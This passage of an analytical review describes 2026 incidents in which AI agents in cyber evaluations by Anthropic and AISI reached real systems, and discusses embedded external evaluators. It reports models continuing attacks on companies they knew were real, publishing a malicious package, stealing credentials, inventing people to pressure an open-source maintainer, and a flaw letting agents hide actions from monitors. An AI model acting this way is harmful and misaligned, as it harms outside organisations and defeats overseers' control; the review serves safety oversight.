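OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published by Anthropic on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

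The tests belonged to Irregular, an outside firm that builds evaluation environments. Each model had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. It was told in the prompt that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the models could reach the internet. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and misuse monitoring that protect its public products, though the models kept their safety training.

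Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage. It took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 put a malicious software package online. Fifteen systems ran it, including one belonging to a security company, and the model then stole and used that company's credentials. The third model, an internal research version, broke into another company's application but stopped after realising that it was real. Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better, although three unplanned incidents can't establish a trend.

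Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An incident is unlikely in any single run, but a company that tests on this scale should expect some. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found, but incidents went unnoticed for up to three months because nobody had read the logs closely enough.

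Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on outside vendors. By October, METR was investigating the incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI, the British government's testing body, had a similar accident days after OpenAI disclosed its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models attacked simulated networks in 122 runs. AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

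Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

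The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so the others came from nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. That proportion is little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

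General security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, after AISI's systems had begun sending data out through an anonymity network. AISI ended all the runs within an hour. It has since begun restricting internet access in its cyber tests, adding monitors that can block an agent while it works, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. The institute admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough.

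### When the test environment is the safeguard

When a capability test is run with the safeguards off, people outside the test depend on the barriers around it for protection. A mistake in a network setting would once have spoiled an experiment, but now it can let a model that is skilled at cyberattacks reach the internet.

Testers don't have to remove every safeguard, though. A classifier that blocks hacking would ruin a test of hacking, but an alarm that goes off when an agent contacts an unknown computer wouldn't affect the result. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about detection. Both companies could have kept detection running and turned off only the blocking. Staff would have had to answer some false alarms, but that seems minor compared with a break-in at another company.

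Containment is harder to reconcile with realism. A sealed network is safer, but real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look weaker than it is. Fictional companies that look fake may let the model recognise a test, but with realistic ones it may not notice when it has left the test. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. This fix is easy and worth making, but it relies on the model to obey. AISI thinks good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay inside.

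### Evaluators inside the companies

The main remedy companies have announced since the accidents is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei promised this for Anthropic on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research, which offers such evaluations itself, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, because it arose much earlier in development, and the May date supports that argument.

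METR and Redwood have already published results from one embedded exercise, in which each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the results, which came out on 22 October. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. An outsider testing the finished product would probably have missed it. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from that summary, and the evaluators weren't free to say what had been removed.

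Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. It would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

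On the same day, more than 100 researchers and other experts signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture seems to fail that condition because, according to Tom's Guide, it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Anthropic has also discussed a role for METR, which would fund its own work. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as the former White House adviser David Sacks question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

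OpenAI signed up four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

Critics say the access falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could easily discourage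 employees from reporting a warning sign that managers have ignored, which is roughly what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

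When OpenAI announced the four assessments, their reports had not yet been published. METR published a deep investigation of Anthropic on 5 November, but it was about how fast AI is speeding up the company's research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish calls it separate from the embedded programme and says, "We redacted a lot", because the details could help others go faster. That may be right, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, according to METR, the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

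GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This would fit well with a safety case, because an insider could check its claims against the logs. For example, a developer might claim that its monitors cover every agent. The summer pilot at OpenAI revealed a way around that kind of protection.

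OpenAI's four assignments mostly concern models that misbehave on their own, so they may reveal little about how well its safeguards resist a determined customer. But Accenture's work for Anthropic includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards, so its reports could reveal more about jailbreaks if Accenture is willing to publish unfavorable findings about a business partner.
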